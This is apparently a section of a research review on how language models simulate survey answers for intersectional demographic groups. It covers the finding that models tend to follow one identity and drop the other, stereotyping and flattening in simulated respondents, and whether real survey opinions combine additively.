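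For each model, question and pair of identities, the test has four steps:

1. For each identity alone, subtract the human share choosing each option from the simulated share. This gives the two signatures.
2. Add the two signatures together.
3. Calculate the model's error for people who have both identities in the same way.
4. Check whether the error for the pair is more similar to the sum or to the better-matching single signature.

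The measure of similarity is the cosine, which compares the direction of two sets of errors and ignores their size:

cos(x, y) = Σ xₖyₖ / (√Σ xₖ² × √Σ yₖ²)

It is 1 when the two patterns are identical apart from their size, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The errors in this invented example are in percentage points.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all | Similarity to the pair's error |
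|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | +12 | −2 | −10 | 0.44 |
| Republicans | −2 | +10 | −8 | 0.96 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | +8 | −18 | 0.88 |
| Black Republicans | +1 | +9 | −10 | |

The Republican signature matches the error for Black Republicans better than the sum does, so this case counts as a collapse onto party.

The cosine ignores size, so a model that used both identities weakly but equally would still match the sum. The test also assumes that real people's views at an intersection are roughly the sum of what each identity predicts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found this to be nearly true in the same data.

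### What would a perfect model score?

A single signature matched the pair's error better than the sum did in 78.4% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, and in 75% to 81% for the other seven models. The test favours single signatures because it picks the better of the two after seeing the result, so these percentages are hard to interpret without a reference point other than 50%. Many of the comparisons are also very close, so small random differences between runs can decide which is closer. The median similarity to the pair's error is 0.96 for the better single signature, 0.94 for the sum, and 0.84 even for the signature of an unrelated third attribute.

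To find the right reference points, Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial pairs for which they knew the answer. In one set, the error for the pair was exactly the sum of GPT-4o-mini's two real signatures. In the other, it was exactly the larger signature. They then added noise taken from the differences between repeated runs of the model, and ran the same test. A single signature won 40.3% of the time under pure addition and 84.3% under pure collapse. They used these figures to rescale the real result:

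collapse index = (78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

An index of 0 means the model behaves like pure addition, and 1 means it behaves like pure collapse. When the test was recalibrated using each model's own noise, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.86 and the eight models ranged from 0.83 to 0.95.

The test can't distinguish between dropping an identity and giving it very little weight, so an index of 0.86 doesn't mean that the model completely ignores one identity in 86% of cases.

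There is a further complication. The models also make large errors when simulating an average American, and this shared error is part of every signature, so adding two signatures counts it twice. If a model and the real population both combined identities by addition, the model's error for the pair would be:

error for the pair = error for A + error for B − error for the average American

Repeating the test with this corrected sum lowered GPT-4o-mini's index to 0.80, and the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Another version of the test uses no human data and measures how each profile shifts a model's answers from those it gives for an average American. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum of two shifts was the best match in only 9.3% of cases, compared with the 29.7% expected from an equally noisy model that added the shifts perfectly.

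Rennard and Xypolopoulos also calculated how much weight to give each signature to reproduce the pair's error. The two weights added up to about 1, which they interpret as a "budget" of one identity. This is weak evidence for a budget, because if a model's errors for Black respondents, Republicans and the average American were all the same, the formula above would give a total weight of 1 even if the model combined the identities perfectly.

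How the weight divides is more informative, because a model that used both identities equally would split it about evenly. For GPT-4o-mini, the identity with more weight had a median share of 92%. The median was still 82% where the two signatures pointed in clearly different directions, which made them easiest to tell apart.

### Adding a third identity

With three attributes, the test compares the sum of all three signatures with each single signature and with the model's measured error for each pair. The full sum was the best match in 7.8% to 10.0% of cases, a pair in 52% to 66%, and a single attribute in roughly a third.

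The full sum is compared with six alternatives, so it would often lose even if it were correct. In artificial data for GPT-4o-mini, the full sum had 67.2% of the wins under pure addition and 6.6% under pure collapse. The observed results are very close to 6.6%.

| Model | Two attributes: one signature wins | Collapse index | Three attributes: full sum wins | Collapse index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
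| GPT-5.5 (two waves) | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (two waves) | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% | 0.94 |

Model size makes little difference. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small enough to run on a single good graphics card, gave similar results to the large commercial models. The two newest models answered questions from only two survey waves, on local crime and safety and on science, and their three-attribute profiles did not include party or religion.

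### Which identities drop out?

A model that can follow only one identity would do best to follow the one that makes more difference to real people's answers. To check how often this happened, Rennard and Xypolopoulos took each collapsed pair and compared the attribute whose signature dominated with the attribute whose human group was further from the general population on that question. These were the same attribute in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. Most of this small improvement over chance came from party.

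In five models with full coverage, gender outweighed the other attributes 12.5 percentage points more often than the human data would justify, and income did so 3 points more often. Religion did so 5 points less often and race 9.5 points less often, even though real groups differ most by these two attributes. The shortfall for race appeared on all 15 topics and was 11.4 points in the wave about racial issues.

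The results for GPT-4o-mini also differ between identities within each attribute. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each identity won than expected from the human data.

| Race or ethnicity | Difference | Religion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +16 | Protestant | +6 |
| Black | −19 | Roman Catholic | +4 |
| Asian | −19 | Atheist | −21 |
| Mixed race | −19 | Jewish | −23 |
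| Hispanic | −22 | | |

Sampling noise probably exaggerates some of these shortfalls, because the comparison uses each human group's raw distance from the population, which noise inflates in small groups. A survey wave of 5,000 people might include about 100 Jewish respondents. In a group that size, noise alone would produce a distance of about 0.07 on an evenly split four-option question, while the average measured distance between a religious group and the population is only 0.088. The figures for Jewish, atheist and mixed-race respondents are therefore less certain than those for larger groups.

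The version of the test without human data doesn't have this problem, and race and religion also come last in it. When GPT-4o-mini received two attributes, its answers followed age in 63% of the pairs that included age, but followed race in only 39% and religion in 35%. When party was paired with race or religion, the answers followed party more than 70% of the time, but they followed age, education and income more often than party. The model's tendency to favor some attributes over others therefore extends beyond politics.

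Newer models don't clearly solve the problem. On the two waves that all the models answered, the shortfall for race was 7.3 points in the earlier models, 6.2 in GPT-5.5 and 8.0 in Claude Sonnet 5.

### Where does the pattern come from?

Developers first train a base model to continue text from a huge collection of documents, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This tuning might seem the likely reason that models neglect race and religion, since developers often use it to make models cautious about sensitive topics.

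Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B using the same prompt, written as a document to complete. The base model had a shortfall of 10.8 points for race and 5.3 for religion. Tuning changed each shortfall by 0.6 points, and switching to the usual chat format changed them by less than half a point. The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5.9 points for race or 2.7 for religion, so tuning could have had a moderate effect but is unlikely to be the main cause of the shortfalls.

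A smaller comparison using Mistral-7B gave similar results. Its base model had shortfalls of 7.3 points for race and 3.6 for religion. But the comparison could reliably detect only changes of at least 5.3 points in the religion figure, so it might have missed even the complete removal of that shortfall. Developers of the commercial models don't release their base versions, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the comparison on them.

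Tuning may still make simulated people more alike in other ways. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between a model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while answering) of different profiles. Adding details such as education and decision style shrank this distance by roughly 35% in the base version of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 59% in the tuned version. The distance measures how distinct the profiles are overall and doesn't show whether the model has lost a particular identity.

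Another possible cause is memorisation. The public dataset OpinionQA includes American Trends Panel results for single groups, but not for intersections. A model that had memorised those results might answer for Black Republicans by reproducing the figures for Republicans. If so, collapse should be most common where the model's single-group answers are most accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided GPT-4o-mini's cases into thirds by accuracy and found that the collapse rates were almost the same, at 78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%.

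### Do better prompts help?

Telling GPT-4o-mini to consider both identities, or asking it to reason step by step, made little difference. A single signature won in 79.4% of cases originally, 79.5% with the instruction and 79.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Both changes made the result worse for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose share rose from 79.7% to 83.1% with the instruction and 85.5% with step-by-step reasoning. These are raw percentages, and a change in the model's noise could account for some of the rise.

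The wording of the task made little difference either. Rennard and Xypolopoulos normally told the model it was an expert demographic researcher. Describing it as a survey simulator, or asking it to simulate individual people, changed the results for Gemma-2-9B and Claude Haiku 4.5 by at most about two points.

The order of the identities had some effect on individual cases but didn't explain the pattern. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos reversed the order, the same attribute won in 76% of cases for Gemma-2-9B and 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the models had followed only whichever identity came first, reversing the order would have changed the winner nearly every time. The checks on wording and order used only one wave.

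Collapse also appeared with all three ways of collecting answers. A single signature won between 75% and 83% of cases whether the model estimated a whole group's answers, played one person at a time, or gave its probability for each answer letter. Playing one person at a time produced noisier distributions because each used only about ten simulated people per question. With that noise, the expected share was about 55% under pure addition and 79% under pure collapse. The observed share was about 78%, still close to pure collapse.

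### Why does the error barely grow?

GPT-4o-mini's error rises only from 0.212 to 0.269 as profiles go from one attribute to three, and much of that rise could be sampling noise. Errors might be expected to grow faster than this if models leave out much of what the prompt tells them. So although the evidence for collapse is strong, there is only weak evidence that models are much less accurate for intersectional groups.

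The answers of a real group defined by one attribute differ from the population's by an average TV of about 0.04 to 0.09. If the effects of two identities add up, leaving one out can raise a model's error by no more than the size of that identity's effect. The models' errors for pairs are between 0.24 and 0.35, so most of that error comes from other problems.

Many of those problems appear before the prompt mentions a second identity. In the earlier example about worrying over bills, high earners differed from the general public by a TV of 0.22, but in GPT-4o-mini's simulation they differed by 0.55. When asked how much Hispanic adults worry about jobs, the model gave exactly the same distribution as for the average American, although the real difference was 0.23. The model's error for the average American is nearly as large as its error for pairs.

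Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether combining the identities properly would help. They estimated each pair by adding the answers for its two identities and subtracting the answers for the population:

estimate for the pair = answers for A + answers for B − answers for everyone

They set any negative shares to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. With GPT-4o-mini's own simulated answers as inputs, the average error was 0.247, slightly worse than the 0.238 from asking about the pair directly. With real people's answers as inputs, the same formula gave an error of 0.062, close to the noise floor. They conclude that the collapse currently reduces accuracy by almost nothing, because the errors for single identities account for most of the error.

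Whether a model is accurate is therefore a separate question from whether it uses every identity it is given. A model that follows only party can be accurate for Black Republicans on a question where race makes little difference, and one that uses both identities can be inaccurate if it exaggerates the effect of each. Improving one also doesn't necessarily improve the other. On the same two waves, GPT-5.5's error was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's, but its collapse rate was about the same.

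A researcher who finds similar errors for women, Black women and Black Republican women can't conclude that the model has distinguished between them. If the simulation is meant to show how Black Republicans differ from other Republicans, a model that drops race will miss that difference even when its overall error looks acceptable. If developers reduce the errors for single identities, the information the model leaves out will also account for a larger share of the remaining error.

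### Would the result hold for other surveys and richer profiles?

Rennard and Xypolopoulos did not preregister their study (publicly commit to an analysis before seeing the results). They repeated the main analysis separately on odd and even waves, and found collapse rates of 77.8% and 78.9% for GPT-4o-mini. The two halves had different questions but many of the same people, so this doesn't confirm the result in a new sample.

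The survey data are also old, collected between 2017 and 2021. The prompts didn't say when the questions were asked, so some of the models' apparent error may reflect real changes in opinion since then. This matters less for the collapse result, which also appears in tests that don't use human answers. But all the evidence comes from closed questions in English, put to people in one country.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) later found a similar reliance on a few attributes in Europe. The researchers gave profiles of 14,000 real people from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each profile had 31 attributes, including 21 answers about personal values. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the models' answers. For example, on a question about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, how much a person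 cared about nature accounted for 62% of the variation that the profiles could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's own answers. When the researchers withheld the leading attribute, the second-ranked one became the leading one on 13 of 15 questions.

These results complicate the finding that models choose an identity with almost no regard for its relevance to the question. Relevance had a clear effect once the profile included personal values, although the models gave too much weight to the most obvious connection. Country, which has a less obvious link to most questions, accounted for 32% of the predictable variation in people's answers but only 9% in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès didn't compare errors for pairs with the sum of two signatures, so their study supports the general pattern but doesn't repeat the test.

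Longer profiles can also weaken the effect of each detail. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared the effect of a trait stated alone with its effect inside a full profile. In open base models, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of its original effect. The remaining effects are small enough to be affected by rounding in the model's calculations, and prompt length or the trait's position could explain some of the loss.

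Profiles based on interviews or past answers may work better, because they contain direct evidence of what a person thinks. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which interviews and detailed survey answers both predicted people's responses much better than age, gender, race and political ideology alone. The choice of information can also matter more than the amount. In another study the paper discusses, a person's three most relevant past opinions were as useful as a profile combining demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions.

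Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested only demographic labels, and say richer profiles could combine identities differently. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that profiles built from data on other subjects rarely did better than stating a single attribute. It also found that profiles need enough evidence about behaviour and a good match to the target population. But it tested only groups defined by one attribute, so it can't show whether richer profiles reduce the collapse at intersections.

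## Which intersectional groups are misrepresented, and in which direction?

Models tend to follow one identity in a profile and neglect the other, but this doesn't determine whether their answers for Black women, for example, are too high or too low. Few studies have enough human answers from intersectional groups to establish the direction. The most detailed comparison covers only climate change. In it, the models' error for women relative to men has opposite signs among White and Black respondents. Other studies report errors in other directions, partly because they measured different things.

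### Climate opinion by race and gender

*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 978 adults to 20 questions from a nationally representative survey in December 2024. Six models received a profile of each person, with their age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and religiosity, and answered each question once. The models ranged from Gemma-3 4B, which can run on a laptop, to GPT-5.

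The researchers converted all answers to a scale where higher numbers mean more concern about the climate, and subtracted each person's real answer from the model's. They then used regression to estimate how this gap differs between women and men with otherwise similar characteristics. A negative figure means the models' answers for women are too low relative to their answers for men.

| Race or ethnicity | People | Women's gap minus men's gap | Standard error |
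|---|---|---|---|
| White | 648 | −0.030 | 0.009 |
| Hispanic | 135 | −0.037 | 0.021 |
| Black | 105 | +0.042 | 0.021 |
| Other | 90 | −0.025 | 0.022 |

The models' answers showed more concern among women than among men for White, Hispanic and Black profiles. In the survey, White and Hispanic women were also more concerned than men, but by a wider margin than in the simulation, which explains the negative figures. Black men in the survey were slightly more concerned than Black women, so the simulation reversed the difference for that group.

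There is good evidence that the error depends on race. In a regression on the whole sample, the figure for women was 0.073 higher among Black respondents than among White ones, more than three times its standard error. The evidence that Black men are really more concerned than Black women is much weaker. If the models' gender difference for Black profiles is close to their overall difference of 0.021, Black women in the survey scored only about 0.02 below Black men. With 105 people, a difference that small could easily be sampling noise. Agreement between the six models doesn't strengthen this evidence, because all six were compared with the same 105 people.

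The figure of +0.042 also can't show whether the models' answers for Black men are too high or too low, because it only compares women with men. It is compatible with Kim and colleagues' claim that models underestimate Black men's concern and overestimate Black women's, and also with their claim elsewhere that models overestimate concern among nearly all Black subgroups.

The data processing also shows signs of problems. The published statistics include answers of 5 and 6 on questions with only four options. The variances match a conversion that divides every scale by five steps, although a four-option question has only three. If the researchers converted the gaps the same way, the true gaps on most questions are larger than reported but in the same direction.

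### Very conservative Black respondents

Kim and colleagues also crossed race and gender with ideology. They describe very conservative Black men as the most underestimated group in their data, with a gap of −0.19, while very conservative Black women had a gap of +0.05. They don't report the size of either group, but their other figures narrow the possible range.

The sample has 105 Black respondents, and 9.1% of all respondents are very conservative. If that share is the same for Black respondents, about ten of them are very conservative. Their average gap is −0.155. Let w be the share of women among them:

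−0.19 × (1 − w) + 0.05 × w = −0.155

This gives w = 0.15, or between 0.12 and 0.17 allowing for rounding. The group must therefore have 1 woman among 6 to 8 people, or 2 women among 12 to 16. Three women would require at least 18 very conservative Black respondents, nearly twice the expected number.

The regression estimates the difference between these women and men at 0.24, and the interaction between gender and ideology is significant at the 5% level. But the standard error is unreliable in a group this small. If the group has only one woman, the regression fits her average exactly, so the standard error doesn't account for how unusual she might be.

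We can use the men's standard error, 0.069, to estimate roughly how much average gaps vary from person to person. If there are seven men, the standard deviation is about 0.069 × √7, or 0.18. A comparison between one woman and seven men would then have a standard error of 0.18 × √(1 + 1/7), or about 0.19, so the difference of 0.24 would be about 1.2 standard errors. With two women and eleven men, it would be about 1.4, and chance could easily produce either result.

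The results for other groups also look like noise. Among very conservative Hispanic respondents, probably about twelve people, the pattern is reversed, with a gap of +0.10 for men and −0.14 for women. Among very conservative White respondents, probably about sixty people, the gender difference is much smaller. Of the 16 combinations of gender and ideology tested across four racial groups, two passed the 5% threshold, and about one would be expected to pass by chance. The researchers didn't correct for the number of tests, and they call their results exploratory.

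The data better support the simpler claim that models understate very conservative people's concern about the climate. Relative to moderates of the same race, the gap for very conservative respondents was −0.065 among White people (about four times its standard error) and −0.203 among Black people (about three times its standard error), though the second figure again depends on very few people.

### Judgements about groups

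A model can also misrepresent groups through the traits it attributes to them. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 human annotators and five open models rated 50 intersectional identity groups in a study of stereotype content, the traits that people associate with a group. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the humans did, and rated White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively.

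In the study, models make judgements about groups rather than answer as members of them. Whether a model attributes good or bad traits to Black transgender women, it might predict their views on taxes accurately or inaccurately. The study is therefore more relevant to using models as raters than as survey respondents.

For each group, Khan and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between the human and simulated ratings. They then calculated a Fidelity Parity Ratio to compare how closely the model matched human ratings for different subgroups. Equal fidelity gives a ratio of 1, and they treat anything below 0.8 as a failure. The threshold comes from American employment guidelines, which treat hiring one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination. For example, if the distance were 0.45 for one group and 0.60 for another, dividing the smaller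 by the larger would give 0.75, a failure. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status.

A ratio doesn't measure how accurate a model is, because a model that was equally wrong about every group would score 1. Sampling noise also makes the distances uneven, so even a perfect simulation would score below 1.

Khan and colleagues address noise in their overall result by comparing it with a human baseline of about 0.32. The average distance between models and humans was 1.5 to 2 times this baseline. But the baseline compares human ratings of different traits, so it doesn't measure how much distance noise alone would produce.

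A model can rate a combined group harshly just by adding its separate biases about each identity. In an example from *LLM GerryMandering*, a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. Together, these biases place Muslim women five points from the reference group (√(3² + 4²)), further than women or Muslims in general. Many audits would report this as an intersectional effect. In the paper's audit of 13 open models and 738 pairs of identities in India, the usual test flagged 7.1% of pairs, while a test that accounted for this addition flagged 3.0%. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the largest effect in every model. The audit included no human answers, so it doesn't show whether these effects are errors.

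### Detailed profiles and small groups

Many researchers add attributes to a profile hoping to get more accurate answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American data from the World Values Survey. Two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered 31 questions for each of more than 2,300 people, once with a profile of up to eight attributes and once with no profile.

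The profiles made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Llama-2-13B matched the person's real answer 37.0% of the time without a profile and 36.6% with one, while Qwen3-4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would match 27.3% of the time. Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that profiles redistribute error between groups and disproportionately distort results for underrepresented ones.

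Their results by group only partly support this. The largest changes do tend to occur in small groups, but they go in both directions:

| Group | People | Llama-2-13B, without → with profile | Qwen3-4B, without → with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm owners | 4 | 41.1% → 38.7% | 33.6% → 39.5% |
| Orthodox Christians | 15 | 30.8% → 31.9% | 32.8% → 37.1% |
| Buddhists | 27 | 34.7% → 36.0% | 40.9% → 38.3% |
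| Black | 206 | 33.7% → 33.9% | 35.2% → 36.8% |
| Low income | about 507 | 34.7% → 36.6% | 36.9% → 38.5% |
| White | about 1,500 | 38.0% → 37.3% | 40.3% → 40.7% |

Four farm owners answering 31 questions give at most 124 answers, so Qwen3-4B's improvement of nearly six percentage points is only about seven answers. The larger groups are more informative. Both models were less accurate for Black respondents than for White ones, with or without a profile, but adding the profile narrowed the gap by about one point. It also slightly improved accuracy for people on low incomes. These changes weren't statistically significant, but they don't suggest that profiles shift error onto disadvantaged groups.

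The prompts combined up to eight attributes, but the results cover only one at a time, so they can't show what happens for intersectional groups.

### Replacing the whole identity

*Readable, Faithful, Used* covers 169 crossed groups from six pairs of attributes, such as race and religion or age and party, and uses real answers from the American Trends Panel. The test replaces the whole identity in a prompt with another and measures how much closer the model's answers move to the second group's real answers.

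Mistral-7B's answers moved closer by an average of only 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In the instruction-tuned version, the movement was 3.9% of the error. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but replacing one age group with the other moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points.

The model also ranked the groups poorly on any given question. The correlation between its ranking and the real one was between 0.06 and 0.11, although the survey data were good enough to allow about 0.8. This poor ranking makes it hard to say in which direction Mistral-7B misrepresents a given cell, because the cells mostly share the same errors. Ignoring identity and predicting each cell's answer from the average of other cells' real answers to the same question was far more accurate. For cells defined by age and party, this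 method had an error of 0.133, compared with 0.300 for the model.

The study's finding that race is a weak point concerns the model's internal representations. It compares how far apart two groups are in those representations with how far apart their real answers are. At the best locations in the model, the correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party but only 0.2 to 0.3 for groups defined by race and religion. At one location, the race and religion correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 depending on the prompt's wording.

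A model's answers can respond to race even when its internal representation of race is weak. Replacing the identity moved the answers 0.0176 closer to the target for race and ideology, one of the largest movements, but only 0.0020 closer for religion and party, the smallest.

### Caricature and flattening

*Out of One, Many* (2022) proposed that a single language model could provide insight into many groups and their intersections, such as Black immigrants and female Republicans. Later studies of written text raised doubts. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang's *CoMPosT* (2023), cited by Taday Morocho and colleagues, found that simulations can caricature social groups by overemphasising stereotypical characteristics and understating the real variety within a group.

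*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities and showed that models flatten groups even when they match the average, according to a summary in *StereoTales* (2026). Flattening means that simulated members of a group are too alike.

Stereotyped writing and wrong survey answers are separate failures. Suppose a model simulates 100 Black women, and every one describes herself as strong and resilient. The writing is a caricature, but 62 of the 100 might still support a policy that 62% of real Black women support. Another model might write varied, believable self-descriptions but put support at 85%. Clichéd prose therefore doesn't show that a model's survey estimates are wrong, and a model with accurate estimates may still write too stereotypically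 to be used in an interview study.

Flattening within groups is also different from making groups too similar to each other. This invented example uses two equally large groups and a yes/no question:

| | Support among conservatives | Support among liberals | Variance within groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Simulation that exaggerates the difference | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |
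| Simulation that ignores the difference | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One simulation makes all conservatives identical and all liberals identical, and the other makes the two groups indistinguishable. People might call either one flattening, but the total variance is the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

In their climate study, Kim and colleagues found that the models' answers had 28% less variance than people's, with lower variance on 19 of the 20 questions. They conclude that models pull groups towards the average, making less concerned groups seem more concerned and vice versa. Sampling noise would create some of this pattern even with a perfect simulation. If a small group's human answers are low by chance, the model will seem to have overestimated that group.

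The paper's regressions also contradict the conclusion for the least concerned group. Very conservative people scored 0.177 below moderates in the survey but 0.254 below them in the simulation. The models narrowed the difference between liberals and moderates from 0.091 to 0.061. After allowing for differences between questions and models, demographic characteristics explained 23% of the variation in people's answers and 38% of the variation in the models' answers. The simulated respondents varied less overall because those with similar profiles gave answers that were too alike.

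Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a more extreme version of the same problem in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among the American respondents, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Chance can't account for this, because random answers from 100 people in seven political categories would give only about 6%.

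Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerated the effect of identity for nearly every combination of question and attribute. When the researchers used the simulated answers to choose which group to target, the models inflated differences between groups by a factor of two to four, and the choice was wrong in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

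### Where the studies agree and conflict

In these studies, adding demographic details didn't reliably make simulated answers more accurate. Taday Morocho and colleagues found no consistent gain over giving no profile. Chen and colleagues found that no model beat their best simple predictor built from real people's answers and demographics. Political identity is the clearest case of exaggeration, which appears in both the climate study and the answers about banks.

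Studies also agree to some extent that accuracy is lower for disadvantaged groups. Hullman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that predictions can be less accurate for historically disadvantaged groups, older people and others who are poorly represented online. The lower accuracy for Black respondents in the World Values Survey data fits this. But lower accuracy doesn't imply that the errors run in a consistent direction, and most of this evidence concerns single attributes rather than combinations of them.

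Results differ on how strongly models respond to identity. Mistral-7B's answers barely moved towards those of the correct group, while identity had far too much influence on the answers of the models Chen and colleagues tested. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since one of those models was Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as small as Mistral-7B.

Part of the conflict may come from the measures. *Readable, Faithful, Used* counts only movement towards the target group's real answers, so a model that exaggerates a real difference can get no credit for moving in the right direction. If real support is 50% in one group and 55% in the target group, a model that moves its estimate from 50% to 90% ends up further from the target than if it had stayed at 50%.

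The way researchers collect answers also affects how different the groups appear. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 49% for one group and 51% for another. The probabilities are almost the same, but if the researcher asks for the single most likely answer, everyone in the first group says no and everyone in the second says yes. *Readable, Faithful, Used* relied on probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues used both single answers and stated distributions, so this could explain some of the difference between their findings, but probably not all of it.

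Studies disagree most sharply about the direction of error for Black Americans' views on climate change. Kim and colleagues found that models overestimated Black respondents' concern by 0.030 relative to White respondents. They cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who used the same survey series and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 underestimated Black respondents' concern. Both samples came from a nationally representative survey, so they should have similar shares of men and women, though Kim and colleagues suggest that a difference in those shares may explain the conflicting results.

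Their own additional tests suggest that the prompt matters more. When the profile stated only race, the models underestimated Black respondents relative to White ones. With the full profile, the models overestimated Black respondents, but removing ideology alone brought the difference to almost zero. The two studies also used different models and survey years, which could explain some of the conflict. A researcher therefore can't use an error measured with one prompt as a general correction for Black respondents. Such a correction is even less justified for Black women or Black conservatives, because there are far fewer human answers to check it against.

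## Do people's views at an intersection follow from each identity taken separately?

If Black Republicans' views follow from those of Black respondents and Republicans, two much larger groups, a researcher can predict their views from the larger groups' answers and check a simulation against that prediction. Otherwise, the researcher needs Black Republicans' own answers to check the simulation.

### Additivity and interaction

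Suppose 50% of a population supports a policy, including 60% of people under 30 and 45% of people in rural areas. Young people are 10 points above the population and rural people are 5 points below it. Adding these differences gives a prediction for young rural people:

50 + 10 − 5 = 55%

If 55% of young rural people support the policy, as the sum of their single attributes predicts, their cell is additive. If 62% support it, the extra 7 points are an interaction, the part of the cell's difference from the population that this sum does not explain.

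The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose 10% of a population calls a comment offensive, compared with 20% in each of two groups. Adding percentage points predicts 30% where the groups overlap, but many statistical models multiply odds. The odds are 1 to 9 in the population and 1 to 4 in each group, which is 2.25 times as high, and applying that factor twice gives 36%. If the actual figure is 36%, the interaction is six points on the percentage scale and zero on the odds scale. The choice of scale matters less when the groups are close to the population and opinion is fairly evenly split, as in the first example, where multiplying odds gives 55.1%.

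Correlated attributes cause a different problem. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, whatever their race. If 90% of Black respondents are Democrats, 74% of Black respondents support it. The simple sum for Black Republicans is 50 + 24 − 30 = 44%, but the true figure is 20%. The sum counts party twice, because the 24-point difference for Black respondents comes entirely from party. A regression with race and party as separate predictors would correctly estimate 20% and find no interaction. The simple sum is therefore least reliable for pairs that rarely occur together.

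### American survey answers are close to additive

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested additivity on real respondents, using the simple sum in percentage points. For each question and each pair of identities shared by at least 100 people, they calculated the weights on each identity's difference from the population that would reproduce the pair's difference. Both weights would be 1 under perfect additivity, and the median for each was 0.95. In the same study, the models' answers mostly reflected one of the two identities.

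Rennard and Xypolopoulos also checked whether the sum matched the pair's answers better than either identity alone. It did in 44.4% of 236,752 comparisons, while an artificial, perfectly additive population sampled in groups of the same size would reach only 49.3%. For pairs with at least 200 people, the figures were 47.8% and 52.5%. They attribute the gap to sampling noise, but the artificial population already includes sampling noise, and the gap is almost the same in the larger groups. Survey weighting or small real interactions could explain it.

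In a further test, real pairs were no farther from the population than the sum predicts. After correcting for noise, their squared distance was 0.0008 less than predicted. Interactions in opposite directions would not cancel out in this test. If the sum puts two cells 5 points above the population and they are really at +12 and −2, their average squared distance is 74 instead of 25. The lack of extra distance is therefore good evidence against large, widespread interactions. Smaller ones could still exist, because weights slightly below 1 reduce the distance and would partly hide them.

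Black Republicans are also in the samples of Black respondents and Republicans, so chance errors in their answers affect both sides of the comparison. To remove this overlap, Rennard and Xypolopoulos predicted each pair from one random half of the respondents and compared the result with the other half. The average total variation distance (TV) was 0.106, less than the 0.134 between two halves of the same pair. The noise floor for one half alone is about 0.095, though, so the sum predicts pairs well but perhaps not perfectly.

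### Why additive groups still become more distinctive

Although pairs of identities show no effect beyond the sum of their separate effects, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that real groups differ more from the population when more identities define them. They used squared distance because it allows an exact correction for sampling noise. The average squared distance was 0.0082 for groups defined by one attribute, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. The average for three attributes is about 2.5 times the average for one, or about 1.6 times in ordinary distance.

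Adding the separate effects of each identity can produce this growth without any interaction between them. Suppose two identities each shift support by 10 points on every question. On half of the questions they shift it in the same direction, so people with both identities differ from the population by 20 points. On the other half the shifts cancel out, so people with both identities match the population. Their average squared difference is (400 + 0) ÷ 2 = 200, twice the 100 for each identity alone. A third unrelated identity with shifts of the same size would raise it to 300.

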